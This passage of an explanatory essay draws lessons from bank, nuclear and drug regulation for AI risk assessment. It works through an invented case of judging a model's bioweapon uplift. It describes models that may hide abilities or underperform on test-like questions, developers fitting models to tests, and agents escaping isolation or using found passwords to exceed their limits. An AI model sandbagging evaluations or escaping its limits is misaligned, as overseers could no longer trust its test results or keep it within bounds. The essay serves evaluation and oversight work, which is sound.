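Later studies mostly support this split. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor of failure for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. Aikman et al. found that simple indicators often outperformed complex ones for large banks in several countries. Jackson (2018) objects that simple comparisons are likely to mislead if they ignore differences in what banks hold. European banks, for instance, still keep their loans to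 large companies on their own books.

Jackson's objection is a good reason not to rely on the leverage ratio alone, and a study by Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) suggests that regulators can combine it with other measures. They tested the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding on 76 large banks. In the combined test, they flagged a bank if it fell below the threshold on any of the three. When they wanted to catch more than 80% of the banks that later failed, the combination raised fewer false alarms than any single measure. It also allowed lower thresholds. To catch 85% of failures, the leverage ratio threshold had to be 5% when used alone, but only 4.15% in combination.

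These studies are not fully independent checks on one another. Sujit Kapadia, one of Buckmann's co-authors, also worked on the Aikman study, and Haldane and Madouros drew on his early results. All the studies cover the same financial crisis.

Another finding by Haldane and Madouros may matter more for AI. They built a model to predict American bank failures from five indicators and fitted it to random samples of 100 banks. On banks outside the sample, it did worse than each of the five indicators used alone. With so few cases, a complicated model fits chance patterns that don't hold for other banks. An AI assessor has even fewer catastrophes to learn from, so she should be wary of an elaborate risk score.

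### Distances, margins and small doses

Nuclear regulators began with a rule almost anyone could apply. In 1950 safety advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed keeping the public a minimum distance from each reactor. The distance in miles was one-hundredth of the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so the public would have to stay about 17 miles away. Power companies wanted to build closer to their customers, and regulators came to accept strong containment buildings in place of much of the distance.

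Some of the original caution remains. American siting rules have long required applicants to assume that a large amount of radioactive material escapes from the core, however unlikely they consider it, and to show that people at the site boundary would receive less than a set dose. Safety systems must also work if any one component fails, no matter how reliable the operator says it is. Emergency planning normally covers about ten miles around a large plant. But since 2023, developers of small reactors have been able to justify a smaller zone with their own calculations, so the regulator again depends on the firm's analysis.

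Drug regulators limit the dose of a new drug and the number of people who take it. Under FDA guidance from 2005, a company can set the first human dose by finding the highest dose that did not harm animals, converting it to a human equivalent and dividing by at least ten. If rats tolerate 62 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the human equivalent is about 10, so the first volunteers receive no more than 1 milligram per kilogram. The first trial usually involves 20 to 80 people, and the final ones may involve thousands.

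Even a wide safety margin fails if the assumption behind it is wrong. In March 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. Human immune cells responded to the drug in a way the monkeys' cells had not, and all six volunteers suffered multiple organ failure, though they survived. The clinic had dosed them about ten minutes apart. European regulators then advised companies to give a risky new drug to one person first and wait before treating the next. With that precaution, the same mistake might have injured one person instead of six.

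### What crude rules cost

A rule that ignores risk burdens safe and dangerous firms alike. OCC (2025) explains that the leverage ratio treats all exposures equally by design, so a strict ratio can discourage banks from low-risk business such as trading US government bonds. American regulators therefore loosened the rule for the largest banks in November 2025, so that it would be a backstop rather than the main constraint. American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks* reports that the change cut capital requirements by less than 2% for the largest banking groups, but by 28% for some of their subsidiaries.

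Crude rules also encourage avoidance. If a government bond and a risky loan require the same capital, a bank has a reason to prefer the loan, which pays more. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, estimate that banks constrained by the leverage ratio raised their risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. They conclude that the extra capital more than offset the added risk. Regulators can therefore accept some avoidance, but they have to keep measuring it.

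A limit on the number of users would have a similar cost for an AI developer. A company with a safe model would lose revenue, and some of the customers it turned away might move to a competitor with no limit.

### Assessing a claim about weapons

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model to 100 million people and claims the model can't help a novice build a biological weapon. The case and its figures are invented.

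The assessor first makes the developer restate its claim so that evidence could disprove it. The developer now claims that people without scientific training are no more likely to complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks with the model than with a search engine. Before the launch date puts pressure on everyone, she also writes down the limit she will impose if she can't reach a judgement. Then she decides what each check can permit.

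| Check | What a good result permits | What a bad or missing result means |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Moving on to inspection | Only named staff may use the model |
| Embedded evaluators | Relying on the developer's records | The developer repeats the affected tests |
| Independent test | Moving on to adversarial review | No public release |
| Adversarial review | Public release in stages | A narrower claim or a fixed limit |
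| Liability | Nothing by itself, since no developer could pay for a successful attack | The developer must add insurance or capital before any release |

The developer files results for eight of the ten tests it had planned. The assessor treats the two missing results as failures until the developer supplies them, and they turn out to be unremarkable. The embedded evaluators then find that the computers recorded nine runs of the main test, but the file lists only three. An engineer had stopped the other six because the model kept refusing to answer. This was probably an honest mistake, but a model that answers in some runs and refuses in others may be hiding some of its abilities, so the assessor has all six repeated.

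The next check is an independent trial with 200 novices, in which half use the model with its safeguards removed and half use only a search engine. Of the 100 people in each group, 14 complete the tasks with the model and nine without it. The difference is five percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from four points worse with the model to 14 points better. The model may therefore give novices no help, or it may more than double their chance of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference, the assessor would need more than 600 people in each group.

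She also gives the model two sets of harmless biology questions that experts consider equally difficult. It gets 83% right on the set that looks like homework and 61% right on the set that looks like a weapons test. It may have learned to be cautious about anything that sounds dangerous, or to hide its abilities. Either way, she can no longer count a low score on a weapons test in the developer's favour.

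The outside challengers then attack the written case, which depends on seven claims all being true. Each added claim gives the case another way to fail, unlike an added check, which helps when any single check can catch a danger. If the assessor is 95% confident in each claim, and the claims are independent, she can be only about 70% confident in the whole case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in part of a safety case about cyberattacks, where 95% confidence in a conclusion that rested on seven components required 99.3% confidence in each.

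At this point the assessor should stop trying to judge whether the model is dangerous. The evidence fits either answer, and the remaining tests all depend on how the model behaves when it might recognise that it is being tested. A larger trial would narrow the statistical range but would not remove that dependence. She doesn't meet the standard that Bloomfield takes from British nuclear practice, which is to understand the risk well enough to accept responsibility for it. She therefore applies the limit she wrote down at the start, which gives access only to 2,000 vetted researchers.

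Suppose one user in a million would try to build a weapon. A full release to about 100 million users would lead to about 100 attempts, while a release to 2,000 similar users would lead to 0.002 on average. The assessor can work this out without knowing whether the model would help with any of the attempts. The true figure for the smaller release is probably higher, since a determined attacker might pose as a researcher or steal an account.

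After three months, nobody has misused the model, but almost certainly nobody has tried, so the assessor has learned almost nothing about whether it could help an attempt succeed. Three months without incident would be informative in a drug trial, because every patient took the drug. She should make any wider release depend on new evidence that doesn't share the old tests' weakness, such as a reliable way to identify the model's knowledge by examining its internals. The limit has given time to develop that evidence, but it has also kept the model from everyone else who could have used it safely.

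### Signs that a check has stopped working

A check can lose its value without anyone changing it. In the study by Buckmann and colleagues, the worst predictor of failure was the risk-weighted ratio, the main measure regulators enforced before the crisis. In North America, where regulators also enforced a leverage ratio, that ratio predicted failure less well than the risk-weighted one. Buckmann and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target, but they accept that differences between regions might explain it.

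An AI assessor can look for the same pattern. If a model's score on her test rises with each version but its score on similar, unfamiliar tasks doesn't, the developer is probably fitting the model to the test. She should also be suspicious if her checks always give the same result, since they may all rely on the same evidence. She can occasionally put models she knows are dangerous through the test. If it used to catch nine in ten of them and now catches six, she should stop relying on it, even if every model that developers submit still passes.

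### Limits already in use for AI

AI developers already use some limits of this kind. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse between releases. OpenAI could not undo a release, because anyone could download the model and keep it. Staged release protects people better when the company runs the model on its own computers, because it can then withdraw access if something goes wrong.

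In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous, so it was setting limits under uncertainty, as an assessor does. One of the protections, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, still depends on recognising which requests are dangerous. Another, a cap on how fast data can leave the computers that store the model, needs no such judgement. If the model fills a terabyte and only a gigabyte a day can leave unnoticed, stealing it without being noticed would take nearly three years.

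All these limits depend on the system staying within them. Unlike a drug, which can't raise its own dose, or a reactor, which can't move closer to a city, an AI agent with access to a company's computers may find a password or a faulty setting that lets it do more than anyone intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposedly isolated. An assessor who relies on a limit should therefore first have a separate team try to break it, using the developer's most capable agents. The assessor should also have the limit enforced by equipment that the system can't change.
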